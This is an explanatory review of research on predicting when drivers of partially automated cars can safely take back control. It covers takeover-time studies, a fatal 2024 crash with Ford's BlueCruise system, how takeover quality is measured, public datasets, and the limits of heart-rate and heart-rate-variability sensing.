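# Driver takeover readiness in partially automated vehicles: predicting it from heart rate and hand movement

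## Why handing control back to a driver is dangerous

Takeover readiness is a driver's present ability to resume control of a partly automated car in time and safely. The automation in today's cars works only under some conditions. A car may steer and keep its distance for an hour on a motorway, then reach a stretch with missing lane markings or a stopped vehicle that its sensors do not detect. The driver, who may have been watching a film, then has to take over. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on the seconds that follow, and some now try to predict the outcome from signals such as heart rate and hand movement. They cannot measure readiness directly, so they infer it from the driver's body and behaviour before the takeover or from the driving afterwards.

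### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, a standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Takeovers mostly concern two of these levels. One is Level 2, or partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road throughout. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious crashes, states in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that the driver's responsibilities include detecting hazards and failures of the automation. Some Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but they must still watch the road.

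At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver may look away. When the car is about to leave those conditions, or when something fails, it issues a takeover request, a signal by sound, light or vibration. The driver then has a limited time to respond, as *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* describes. The car therefore has to detect its own limits at Level 3, whereas at Level 2 the driver has to detect them, possibly without any signal.

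Most readiness research assumes Level 3 automation and a takeover request, while most automated cars on sale are Level 2. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies containing 520 experimental conditions, of which 458 involved Level 3 or above and 486 included a takeover request. The NTSB cites an industry study of 2023 models from manufacturers that account for 80% of the US passenger fleet. In that study, 54% of the new cars had lane centring and 68% had adaptive cruise control, which means that more than half could operate at Level 2. A model trained on how drivers respond to a takeover request may be of limited use when the car doesn't issue one.

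### One takeover, step by step

In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed the stages of a takeover separately. They put 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a fixed-base simulator of a German motorway. One group drove manually. While the automation drove, another group watched the road, a third read newspaper articles on a tablet, and a fourth played Tetris, which the researchers chose because players find it hard to break off.

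A takeover begins when the automation reaches a limit. The simulated car recognised every limit correctly and left the driver time to spare, but real cars do not always do this. In the real-vehicle tests of *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before they left the lane.

In the simulator, the request to take over was a picture of red hands on a red steering wheel, together with a warning sound. After a highly distracting drive, 90% of drivers had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6 to 7 seconds, and had switched the automation off within 7 to 8 seconds. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, moving the arms from a task back to the wheel took longer than perceiving and processing the request, which may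 explain why the limbs lag behind the eyes.

Drivers can take back control before they understand the scene around them. In a simulator study, Kuehn and colleagues used the first glance at a mirror and the first glance at the speedometer as rough markers of understanding. Distracted drivers took 12 to 15 seconds to make these glances, so many were probably in charge of a car at motorway speed for several seconds before they knew what was beside or behind them. They reached that stage up to 5 seconds later than people who had been driving manually in the same situation. Drivers who had only been monitoring the automation, as Level 2 requires, were also slower than manual drivers, though by less. All these figures come from a simulated car that kept driving until the person switched off the automation and would brake hard to avoid a collision, so drivers had somewhat less need to hurry than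 on a real road.

The usual measure is takeover time, the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate control input. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) note that researchers generally detect that input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal passes 10% of its travel. The driver gains stable control later, after settling the car's speed and lane position. Takeover quality is how well the driver manages this last stage, and it must be measured separately.

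### Losing track of the road

Drivers lose attention to the road even when they have nothing else to do. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that prolonged passive monitoring lowers vigilance, slows takeovers and raises the risk of a crash when the automation fails. This is a problem for Level 2 automation, which relies on such monitoring for safety.

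Non-driving tasks add to the problem by reducing drivers' awareness of the situation around them. A widely used account by the psychologist Mica Endsley divides this awareness into perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending them and projecting what they will do next. A driver who looks up from a phone sees a lorry ahead almost at once, but takes longer to work out whether it is slowing and whether the car on the left will have drawn level in two seconds. Researchers call a driver in this condition "out of the loop". The kind of task also matters, because tasks compete for particular capacities. Reading occupies the eyes, so readers glance at the road less often than people doing a listening task, and they take over more slowly and less steadily.

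A fast takeover can still be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues point to several experiments in which drivers under mental load or a short time budget (the seconds between the request and the hazard) responded quickly but braked or steered severely. This is partly because short takeover times occur in urgent situations. Takeover time also measures only how soon a driver responds, so a driver who swerves into an occupied lane one second after the chime still has a very short takeover time.

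It is just as easy to misread a slow takeover, because the driver may have been able to act sooner but seen no need to. Zhang and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on braking in ordinary cars, between the ability to respond quickly and the motivation to do so. When drivers have time, they check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take the wheel, and training should not discourage this.

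### How long takeovers take

Across the 520 conditions in Zhang and colleagues' collection, mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds overall. These are group averages, so individual times vary more widely. The longest mean came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. One of the shortest, 0.87 seconds, came from people braking for a conspicuous red stop sign.

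Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) examines routine handovers, such as a planned motorway exit, which the two researchers thought the field had neglected in favour of emergencies. They had 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 travel at 70 mph in a simulator, with and without a secondary task, and issued takeover requests at intervals of 30 to 45 seconds in normal traffic (Claims Journal, 2017). Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, with longer times when they had been doing the secondary task. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers advise designers to consider the whole range of times and not only the average.

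Liang and colleagues reach a similar view from the wider literature. They find no consensus on a takeover time that holds in all situations. They also note that the distribution of takeover times typically has a long right tail, with most drivers clustered at the short end and a non-negligible minority needing far longer. A time budget based on the average is therefore too short for that minority.

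Zhang and colleagues looked for what lengthens a takeover by comparing pairs of conditions within the same study, which comes closest to isolating a cause. The table gives the average differences in takeover time; an asterisk marks averages based on five or fewer studies.

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device instead of having free hands | +1.33 s |
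| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
| Traffic around the car instead of none* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| A request that the driver can anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| A request instead of no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request* | −1.41 s |

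The largest entry is the least alarming, since it mostly means that drivers use the time they have. A handheld phone is more worrying because it delays them by more than a second, while a mounted screen delays them by about a third of a second. Age had no consistent effect, although it is the factor many people would have guessed first.

The practice effect suggests that the average of 2.72 seconds is too short. In 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not a driver's first, whereas a request on a real road may well be. The average also leaves out drivers who never responded. On the other hand, nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt and people may feel less need to hurry, which would lengthen takeover times. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers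 in real cars reported by four manufacturers. The simulator evidence is probably better for showing what makes takeovers longer or shorter than for predicting how many seconds they take.

Whether a takeover time is safe depends on the car's speed. At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres per second, so a 5-second time budget gives the driver about 69 metres. A driver who takes over in 2 seconds travels about 28 metres before making the first deliberate input, which leaves about 42. A hard stop from 50 km/h, at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, takes only 14 metres, so the driver can stop well within the remaining distance.

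At 120 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in five seconds. The same hard stop takes 79 metres, so a driver who means to stop within that distance must be braking within about 2.6 seconds. The average response time in the pooled studies was 2.72 seconds, which is slightly too long.

Giving every driver half a minute to take over would not remove the danger. The car's sensors would have to recognise the problem that far ahead, and Liang and colleagues report that beyond some point extra time stops making takeovers safer. Drivers may also mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

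### A crash with twelve seconds of clear road

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was heading east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, switched on. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), killing the Honda's driver. According to the NTSB, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the impact.

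Investigators could not determine why the Honda had stopped, though its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit. They found that an attentive driver had a fair chance of avoiding the Honda. The road was straight and lit, and at the Ford's speed the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. A woman driving ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda.

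The car gave no takeover request. Its emergency braking system had not detected a hazard, and Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph because it was concerned about false alarms and unnecessary sudden braking. The driver did get two alerts about his gaze, each a chime with a visual warning, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. Each alert meant that a camera on the steering column had registered him looking away from the road for at least 5 continuous seconds. Eight seconds is nearly three times the average takeover time in the pooled studies.

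In the last 5 seconds before the crash, the driver looked back and forth between the windshield and the central screen, which showed the route to a charging station. His glances at the screen lasted between 1 and 1.6 seconds. His glances at the road totaled at most 0.4 seconds according to the NTSB's account of the recorded data, and about 1 second according to its analysis. His final glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told the police. The investigators attributed the crash to distraction stemming from overreliance on the automation, and named the car's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing factor.

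One detail in the recorded data bears directly on prediction. Throughout those 5 seconds the driver-monitoring system classed this man as attentive, with medium to high confidence. A forward glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to restart its 5-second count of time spent looking away, and he kept supplying such glances. The car did have an estimate of its driver's state, then, and the estimate was wrong at the only moment when it mattered. (The crash has since fed into an argument over what regulators should require of such systems.)

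A better reading of his gaze would have helped, but a takeover depends on more than the driver's state. Azimi and colleagues had simulator drivers take over for either a pedestrian or a crash scene ahead, while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or performing a memory task. The type of hazard affected their driving more than the secondary task did, with longer and more variable manoeuvres for pedestrians than for crash scenes. This was a single experiment, and its tasks left the eyes and hands free, so it does not show that using a phone is safe. Still, the result is a problem for predicting readiness from the body alone, since the same pulse and the same resting hands could precede a good or bad takeover, depending on what is in the road. A predictor has to judge whether a particular driver will manage a particular takeover at that moment.

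## Choosing what to predict and staging takeovers to measure it

Before training a predictor, researchers have to define what counts as managing a takeover in terms a computer can measure from a recording. The most basic target is whether the driver responds at all. The San Antonio driver did not, but in experiments nearly everybody does. In *Effects of in-vehicle auditory interactions on takeover performance*, Hwang, Choi and Kim took 50 drivers through seven simulated Level 2 drives each, with a hazard in every drive, and recorded only two failures to respond. A model that always predicted a response would have been right more than 99% of the time, but useless because it would have missed both failures.

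Hwang and colleagues also scored takeover success, defined as taking control without hitting anything or driving onto the pavement. Success measures safety more directly than any reaction time does, but it is crude because a driver who misses a pedestrian by a few centimetres gets the same score as one who stops with room to spare.

Most researchers predict takeover time, takeover quality or both, and a few measure how long the driver needs to regain stable control. Others use observers' ratings instead of driving performance. In *Driver-Net* (2025), two experts labelled video clips "ready" or "not ready". Ratings can be collected without any crashes, but a model trained on them learns to predict the raters' judgments, which may be wrong.

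### When the clock starts and stops

The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the interval from the start of the takeover request to the start of manual driving. According to Liang and colleagues, some researchers consider manual driving to start when the driver is physically ready, for instance with a hand on the wheel or a press of the button for manual mode, while others consider it to start with the driver's first conscious input to the wheel or brake.

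The second reading gives a better target. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to become physically ready hardly changed between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. If all drivers grab the wheel about equally soon, there is little variation to predict. A hand on the wheel also doesn't show that the driver has decided what to do.

Changing the end point can double the measured time. Kuehn and colleagues' distracted drivers took about twice as long to switch off the automation as to look at the road. Researchers often use the same familiar terms for times measured to different end points. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *ViE-Take*, measure the time to a button press and call it reaction time. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, "takeover time" is the time from the driver's takeover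 to the collision, so longer is better.

Level 2 experiments usually have no takeover request from which to time the driver's reaction. Hwang and colleagues timed it from the moment the car in front braked or a pedestrian stepped out, so their reaction times include the time drivers needed to notice the hazard. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* separates out another component, the "hands-on time" that a driver needs to get hold of the wheel. Its 32 simulator drivers took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to steer when the automation failed in a bend. That is well below the average for takeovers in the pooled studies, but it doesn't mean Level 2 drivers are safer, since none of the 32 stayed in their lane.

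### Putting a number on quality

The commonest measure of quality is time to collision:

time to collision = distance to the obstacle ÷ closing speed

A 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives a time to collision of 3 seconds. The formula assumes that both speeds stay constant, so the value changes as the driver acts, and researchers usually keep the lowest value of the whole manoeuvre. If the driver waits one second and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the gap has shrunk to 20 metres when braking starts, and the minimum time to collision is 2 seconds. If the driver waits two seconds before the same braking, the closing speed reaches zero only as the bumpers touch, and the minimum is zero.

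Minimum times to collision from different experiments are hard to compare because they depend on the time budget. If a car issues its takeover request 3 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle, the minimum cannot exceed 3 seconds, however well the driver responds. With a 7-second budget, the limit rises to 7 seconds.

Time to collision also ignores anything beside the car. Anticipated collision time includes these hazards by dividing the shortest distance between the outlines of two vehicles, in any direction, by the rate at which that distance is shrinking. If a car drifts towards a lorry travelling alongside at the same speed, with 1.5 metres between them closing at 0.5 metres per second, the anticipated collision time is 3 seconds. Time to collision has no value here because the car is not closing on anything ahead.

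Lane deviation measures how far the car strays sideways, either as the largest distance from the intended path or as the standard deviation of its position in the lane. In *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, a takeover ends when the car is back within 0.7 metres of its path. Peak braking is the largest deceleration during the manoeuvre. A high peak usually indicates a rough takeover, but braking hard is the right response when a child runs into the road. Peak braking is therefore hard to interpret without the time to collision.

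Wang and colleagues used a scale from an ISO technical report that combines such measures into one judgement. Its five levels are loss of control (such as a collision), danger to oneself or others (such as a near miss), driving errors (such as late braking), imprecise control and faultless driving. A single judgement is easier to interpret than four separate measurements, but someone has to decide when imprecise control becomes a driving error.

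### Why the quickest driver may not be the safest

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, measured speed and quality in the same takeovers. In a fixed-base simulator at Delft University of Technology, 57 drivers each took over nine times on a motorway, 7 seconds before reaching a crash that blocked the lane, and had to change lanes to get past. After exclusions, 466 takeovers remained.

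The researchers recorded when each driver looked at the road, pressed the button for manual mode and made the first conscious input. They measured takeover quality by the minimum time to collision and the largest steering angle, acceleration and deceleration. They then trained a model on the drivers' age, experience and driving style, and tested whether it improved when they added situational awareness and spare capacity, meaning what drivers felt able to handle minus what the takeover demanded.

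The more useful factor depended on what the model was predicting. Situational awareness reduced the model's error for the button press by 9%, while spare capacity made no significant difference. For takeover time, spare capacity reduced the error by 12% and situational awareness by 6%. Spare capacity also had the larger overall influence on takeover quality. An alert driver may therefore press the button promptly but have too little capacity left to steer well around the crash. Liang and colleagues point out that taking over quickly by braking hard gives the following car less time to react.

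These results are more useful for explaining takeovers than for predicting them, because a car could not have much of the data in advance. Drivers rated their capacity after each takeover, when they already knew how it had gone, and many of the eye measurements came from after the request.

The Delft drivers also rated their own takeovers, including whether they had been given enough time. That rating would be a poor target because it depended mainly on stable traits such as gender, patience and driving experience. Neither situational awareness nor spare capacity significantly improved predictions of it. A model trained on this rating would mostly reflect those traits, which do not change from minute to minute.

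Hwang and colleagues found that slower reactions went with fewer successful takeovers, but the correlation was only −0.43, so reaction time accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in success. The choice of measure also affected which tasks looked dangerous. Drivers reacted about a tenth of a second later when they dictated text messages or did the hardest of three memory tasks than when they did nothing else. Dictating also reduced the odds of avoiding a collision to about a third of their level with no other task, but the hardest memory task had no significant effect on success. The researchers suspect that drivers changed their behaviour to keep the hardest task manageable.

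### Turning seconds into classes

Many models predict a class, such as fast, normal or slow, rather than a number of seconds. Researchers have to choose the cut-offs between classes, and readers need to know them to interpret an accuracy figure.

Wang and colleagues used the mean and standard deviation of their own data to classify reaction times as "short" (at least one standard deviation below the mean), "long" (more than one above) or "medium" (everything else). They report that their times follow a normal distribution, in which 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean. A model that always predicted "medium" would then score about 68%, while their best model averaged 65%. The actual share of medium times was probably lower than 68%, since it was only 45% among drivers in an agitated, unhappy mood, but 65% is still not obviously better than a constant guess.

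Cut-offs of this kind also shift with the sample, so a 3.5-second takeover could be "medium" in one experiment and slow in another. Liang and colleagues' review includes an experiment in which young drivers in dense traffic averaged 3.52 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.17, so "medium" would run from 2.35 to 4.69 seconds. In another experiment, people watching a video averaged 1.95 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.07, so "medium" would end at 3.02 seconds.

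A fixed cut-off avoids this but can leave very few takeovers in the slow group. Imagine 100 takeovers, of which 40 last more than 3 seconds and 5 last more than 6. A model that labels every takeover "fast" would be 60% accurate with a 3-second cut-off and 95% accurate with a 6-second one, despite missing every slow driver. The later cut-off may be the one that matters for safety, but it leaves only five slow takeovers to learn from.

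Researchers can also divide takeover quality into classes. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* converts the minimum time to collision into levels of risk. Whatever the measure, two nearly identical takeovers can fall on opposite sides of a class boundary, and the model has to treat them as different.

### How long drivers take to settle

A driver may still be weaving after making the first input. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) measured how long this lasts and whether the driver's body settles at the same pace as the driving. They combined two experiments in Ljubljana, covering 58 drivers and 704 takeovers. The drivers followed a 13-kilometre city route in a moving simulator while playing a puzzle game on a phone. Four times per journey, the car used a tone and a countdown to give them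 5 seconds' notice to take over.

The researchers divided the recording after each takeover into windows of two or five seconds. A new window began every two seconds, and the last began 12 seconds after the takeover. They considered a measure settled once its average no longer differed significantly from its average in any later window.

| Measure | Settled after the takeover |
|---|---|
| Deceleration | about 2 s |
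| Share of time looking away from the road | about 2 s |
| Pupil diameter | about 6 s |
| Variation in steering angle | about 8 s |
| Speed | 8 to 10 s |
| Heart rate | about 10 s or more |
| Skin conductance (rapid component) | not within the period measured |

These times start at the takeover, so the driver's reaction time must be added to them. Steering and speed alone took longer to stabilize than the 6 seconds that Gruden and colleagues found as the average time budget in the literature. Many drivers would therefore reach the hazard before they were driving steadily.

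The heart-rate result is much weaker than you would expect from 704 takeovers, because drivers' arm movements disturbed the wristband so badly that many readings were missing. Judging by the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests, the steering comparison used more than 600 takeovers, but the heart-rate comparison used only about 100 with five-second windows and about 40 with two-second windows. With so few takeovers, a test can easily miss a real change, so a signal can appear to settle earlier than it does.

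Group averages also hide drivers who are slow to regain control. Gruden and colleagues cite an experiment in which about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of each minute outside their lane, for over five minutes after taking over. In another series of experiments, drivers said "stable" when they felt in full control, which took 11.5 to 28.7 seconds on average. Settling time includes a dangerous period that takeover time leaves out, but it is an awkward target because it depends heavily on how researchers define "settled".

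The body's slow recovery also affects the model's inputs. In earlier work by the Ljubljana group, a takeover request affected skin conductance for about 20 seconds and heart rate for almost 60 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton issued requests every 30 to 45 seconds. At that pace, a heart signal recorded before one takeover may still contain the response to the previous request.

### Staging a takeover

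In a typical experiment, participants practise, then do a task while the simulated car drives itself. When a hazard appears, the car signals the participant to take over. The participant later switches the automation back on, and the cycle repeats. A simulator lets researchers put the same stopped car at the same distance in front of every participant without injuring anyone.

Researchers occupy drivers with either standard tests or everyday activities. The usual test is the n-back, in which participants compare or repeat items from n steps back in a sequence, so a larger n is harder. In a separate study by Hwang and colleagues, 25 participants rated the workload, on average, at 11 for both the 0-back and listening to an audiobook, 29 for dictating messages, and 57 for the 2-back. The n-back makes experiments comparable, while everyday tasks are more realistic but less uniform. With either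 kind of task, participants work when told to, whereas on a real road they might put the phone down as traffic gets heavier.

Some participants glance up at the road during their task and others don't. One method described in *PADA-AD Test* removes this difference by blacking out the road until the takeover request, so everyone starts equally uninformed. This is a drawback when building a predictor, because whether drivers glance up might have helped predict how well they would do.

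The correct response to a takeover request depends on the hazard. *A dataset on the physiological state and behavior of drivers* (Meteier, Capallera and colleagues, 2023) includes an experiment in which the car requested takeovers for a deer, a frog, a traffic cone and a can, and twice for nothing. Participants could decline to take over if they saw no danger. A driver who left the automation on for a can had made a reasonable decision, which careless labeling would record as a failure to respond.

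Researchers often set the time budget by triggering the request at a chosen time to collision. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* uses 4 and 5 seconds at speeds of 60, 80 and 100 km/h. A stationary obstacle would be 67 metres away with 4 seconds at 60 km/h and 139 metres away with 5 seconds at 100 km/h, so drivers with similar budgets see quite different scenes. Gruden and colleagues cite a study in which drivers reacted fastest with a 3-second budget but most safely with 7 seconds.

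A short time budget also limits the longest reaction time that can be measured. In Hwang and colleagues' study, hazards led to a collision after 2 seconds, so no reaction could take longer. They recorded a reaction time of 2 seconds for the two drivers who never responded, and a model trained on those data would treat a failure to respond as a slow response.

With repeated trials, one participant can supply ten takeovers in an afternoon, but participants soon learn what to expect. In the Delft experiment, the request came 30 to 60 seconds into each of nine drives. Some of the Ljubljana drivers followed the same route four times, with requests at the same places. Practice before the experiment adds to this learning. Hwang and colleagues gave everyone at least four practice drives, and most of Meteier and colleagues' experiments began with three mock requests. Such data contain no truly first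 takeover, which the pooled studies suggest takes about one second longer than the next.

To keep practice from favouring one condition over another, researchers usually vary the order of conditions, often with a Latin square, in which each condition appears equally often in each position. Participants still become just as practised over the course of the experiment.

Excluding takeovers from the data can hide the effect of expecting the request. Liang and colleagues discarded 16 Delft takeovers in which the participant either took control before the request or forgot to press the button for manual mode. Taking over early suggests that the participant was waiting for the request. Forgetting the button could be fatal in a real car, but the cleaned data contain no examples of it for training a model.

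### Data that anyone can use

A builder without a simulator can start from public recordings. The four collections below pair signals from the driver with measurements of takeovers.

*Driver Distraction Detection in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes TD2D ("Takeover during Distracted L2 Automated Driving"), a dataset from Hwang and colleagues. Fifty drivers, half of them women, with ages spread evenly from the twenties to the sixties, each completed ten drives at 50 km/h. One drive had no secondary task, and the others involved reading, texting, games, an audiobook or the n-back. After 50 to 130 seconds, a pedestrian stepped out or the car ahead stopped, leaving 2 seconds to avoid a collision. A chest strap recorded the heart's electrical signal, a wristband recorded pulse and skin conductance, and glasses tracked the eyes. Of the 500 drives, 444 have complete signals.

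TD2D is unusual in covering Level 2 with so many tasks and two different heart sensors. Its 2-second limit makes it unsuitable for predicting which drivers will need 8 seconds to take over after a request. It labels both the task a driver was doing and how the takeover went. These labels are easy to confuse, but recognising that a driver is texting is not the same as predicting how the takeover will go.

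Meteier and colleagues' collection is the largest, with 346 drivers in six experiments, though one involved only manual driving. The other five varied mental workload, lack of sleep, weather and the form of the takeover request. All six recorded the heart's electrical signal, skin conductance and breathing. In five of the six, drivers wore electrodes on two fingers of one hand, which may have made that hand move less naturally.

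In one experiment, a recording fault made the pedal data unusable, so it can't be used to determine when the drivers braked. Some of the precomputed features for the same experiment cover the period from 8 seconds before each takeover situation to 1 second after it. Predicting a takeover requires recalculating these features without the final second.

The Delft recordings, which include heart rate and eye movements, are also public (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025, *Data underlying the research on driver takeover responses in conditionally automated driving*). ViE-Take has no heart data, but its cameras followed the face, eyes, head and upper body of 21 people aged 23 to 29. The researchers had used video clips to put them into different moods.

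| Dataset | Drivers | Takeover situations | Warning | Signals from the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD2D | 50 | 500 | None; 2 s to collision | Heart, pulse, skin conductance, eyes |
| Meteier and colleagues | 346 | 1 to 9 per drive or session, by experiment | Request | Heart, skin conductance, breathing |
| Liang and colleagues (Delft) | 57 | 513 | Request, 7 s | Heart rate, eyes |
| Wang and colleagues (ViE-Take) | 21 | 252 | Request | Face, eyes, head, posture |

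Other datasets help with parts of the problem. *A multimodal driver monitoring benchmark dataset for driver modeling* (Dargahi Nobari and Bertram, 2024) contains recordings of 50 people in five simulated driving scenarios, meant for comparing driver-monitoring systems. Data from real roads are scarcer. *Dataset of physiological signals in the use of advanced driver assistance systems* (De Castro, Silva and colleagues, 2026) covers heart rate, skin conductance, breathing, and muscle and brain activity in Brazilian traffic, but from only seven drivers. The ADAS-TO dataset in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), available on request, includes real takeovers with video of the road ahead and data from the car.

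## Measuring the heart and testing what it predicts

Three of the four main public datasets on takeovers include heart data. A heart sensor works in the dark and when the driver's face is turned away from the camera, and many drivers already wear a watch that measures their pulse. A car could read that pulse for a whole journey without the driver having to do anything. This would improve safety only if the pulse before a takeover request helps to predict the takeover that follows, and the evidence that it does is weaker than one might expect from the number of recordings.

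### How sensors detect a heartbeat

Every heartbeat begins with an electrical impulse that spreads through the heart muscle and makes it contract. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records this impulse through electrodes on the skin. As the main pumping chambers contract, the trace shows a tall, narrow spike called the R wave. Software finds each spike and measures the interval to the next, usually in milliseconds. The narrow spike lets the software time a beat to within a few milliseconds, but the electrodes have to stay attached. Meteier, Capallera and colleagues (2021), in *Classification of Drivers' Workload Using Physiological Signals in Conditional Automation*, put one on each driver's right wrist and one above each ankle, a setup few people would tolerate for everyday driving.

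Smartwatches use photoplethysmography (PPG) instead. A small lamp shines into the skin, and a sensor beside it measures how much light comes back. Blood absorbs some of the light, so the reading dips each time a pulse of blood reaches the wrist, and the software counts each dip as a beat. The dip is rounder than an R wave, so its exact timing is harder to determine. It also comes a fraction of a second after the heart contracts. If that delay never changed, the intervals between pulses would match those between heartbeats. According to Topol (2026), in *The Big Holes in Wearable Heart Rate Variability And Readiness Scores*, this is basically the case only at rest.

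Movement causes a bigger problem because it shifts the sensor against the skin and moves the blood underneath. A driver who drops a phone and grabs the wheel is moving the wrist with the watch on it.

### Why a faster heart is ambiguous

Without nerve input, an adult's heart would beat about 100 times a minute. Two branches of the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the body without conscious control, adjust that pace. The parasympathetic branch slows the heart, and its effect can change within a beat or two. The sympathetic branch speeds the heart up, but its effect takes several seconds to build and longer to fade. A rise in a driver's heart rate from 70 to 80 beats a minute could come from less parasympathetic activity, more sympathetic activity, or both.

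Mental effort, stress, fear and physical movement can all shift this balance in the same direction. Heart rate could rise by the same ten beats a minute in a driver who is doing a difficult sum, reading an infuriating email, reaching for a bag on the back seat or watching a lorry drift into the lane. Only the driver watching the lorry is already looking at the hazard. The heart also speeds up slightly as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out, so talking can alter its rhythm.

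Alrefaie's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Prediction of Drivers' Performance in Highly Automated Vehicles*, shows that heart rate reveals little about what a driver is doing. In a simulator, 33 drivers aged 20 to 30 each took over three times, once after writing emails, once after playing Twenty Questions, and once after doing nothing. Heart rate was higher during both tasks than without one, but it did not differ detectably between them. The two tasks are very different for a takeover, because writing emails drew drivers' eyes to a tablet, while Twenty Questions left them free to watch the road. Everyone's heart rate also peaked at the start of the session, which Alrefaie attributes to anticipation of the experiment.

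Researchers usually measure skin conductance alongside heart rate. Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, and the sympathetic branch alone controls the sweat glands, so a rise in conductance is a clearer sign of arousal than a rise in heart rate. Researchers split the signal into a slowly drifting level and rapid responses that last a few seconds. According to Meteier and colleagues, a person at rest typically has between one and five spontaneous responses a minute, and a highly aroused person has more than 20. Skin conductance still doesn't show whether the arousal came from a near miss on the road or something unrelated to driving, such as a game of Tetris.

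### What one missed beat does to the numbers

Besides the average rate, researchers use heart rate variability, the variation in time between successive heartbeats. It tends to fall when people concentrate hard. Two measures dominate:

SDNN = the standard deviation of the intervals between beats

RMSSD = the square root of the mean squared difference between each interval and the next

SDNN reflects all the variation in a recording, including slow drift, while RMSSD reflects only changes from one beat to the next, which come mostly from the fast parasympathetic branch.

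Suppose a sensor records intervals of 800, 820, 790, 830 and 810 milliseconds between heartbeats. Their mean is 810 milliseconds, which corresponds to 74 beats a minute. The successive differences are 20, −30, 40 and −20. Their squares are 400, 900, 1,600 and 400. The mean of the squares is 825, and its square root is about 29 milliseconds.

Suppose the driver's wrist moves and the software misses the beat between the third and fourth intervals. Those two intervals merge into one of 1,620 milliseconds, and the differences become 20, 800 and −810.

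| | Every beat detected | One beat missed |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (ms) | 800, 820, 790, 830, 810 | 800, 820, 1,620, 810 |
| Mean heart rate | 74 per minute | 59 per minute |
| SDNN | 16 ms | 405 ms |
| RMSSD | 29 ms | 657 ms |

One missed beat multiplied RMSSD by 23. It also made the driver look calmer, because a slow heart rate with high variability usually indicates rest. A predictor could therefore misclassify a driver who is busy with both hands as relaxed.

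Software can reject an implausible interval, such as one of 1,620 milliseconds, but this leaves less data. In this example, only one pair of neighbouring intervals would remain, and a single difference of 20 milliseconds is a poor basis for any estimate.

Short windows also contain too few beats, even when the sensor works perfectly. At 74 beats a minute, a 3-second window holds three or four beats, giving two or three intervals and one or two differences between them. Some specialists recommend at least five minutes of recording for SDNN or RMSSD. Meteier and colleagues cite studies that got reliable values from much shorter recordings, but still needed about 10 seconds for heart rate and 30 seconds for RMSSD.

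Longer windows have a drawback too, because they are slower to reflect a change in what the driver is doing. A driver who put the phone away 20 seconds ago may be watching the road now, but most of the data in a one-minute average still comes from when the driver was using the phone.

### Checking a watch against an electrocardiogram

In *MUST*, Sheem, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts takeovers from smartwatch signals and tested its pulse sensor separately. Fifteen people wore the team's own wrist device, an ECG sensor and a Samsung Galaxy Watch 7. They sat still, turned a steering wheel, watched a video and used a phone for one minute each, then repeated the sequence. The researchers compared the devices over 120-second sliding windows.

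The team's device measured heart rate accurately, differing from the ECG by 1.49 beats a minute on average, and it lost less than 3% of the signal even during phone use. It was less accurate for heart rate variability, with average errors of 12.8 milliseconds for RMSSD and 11.4 milliseconds for SDNN, or about 15% and 13% of the average ECG values.

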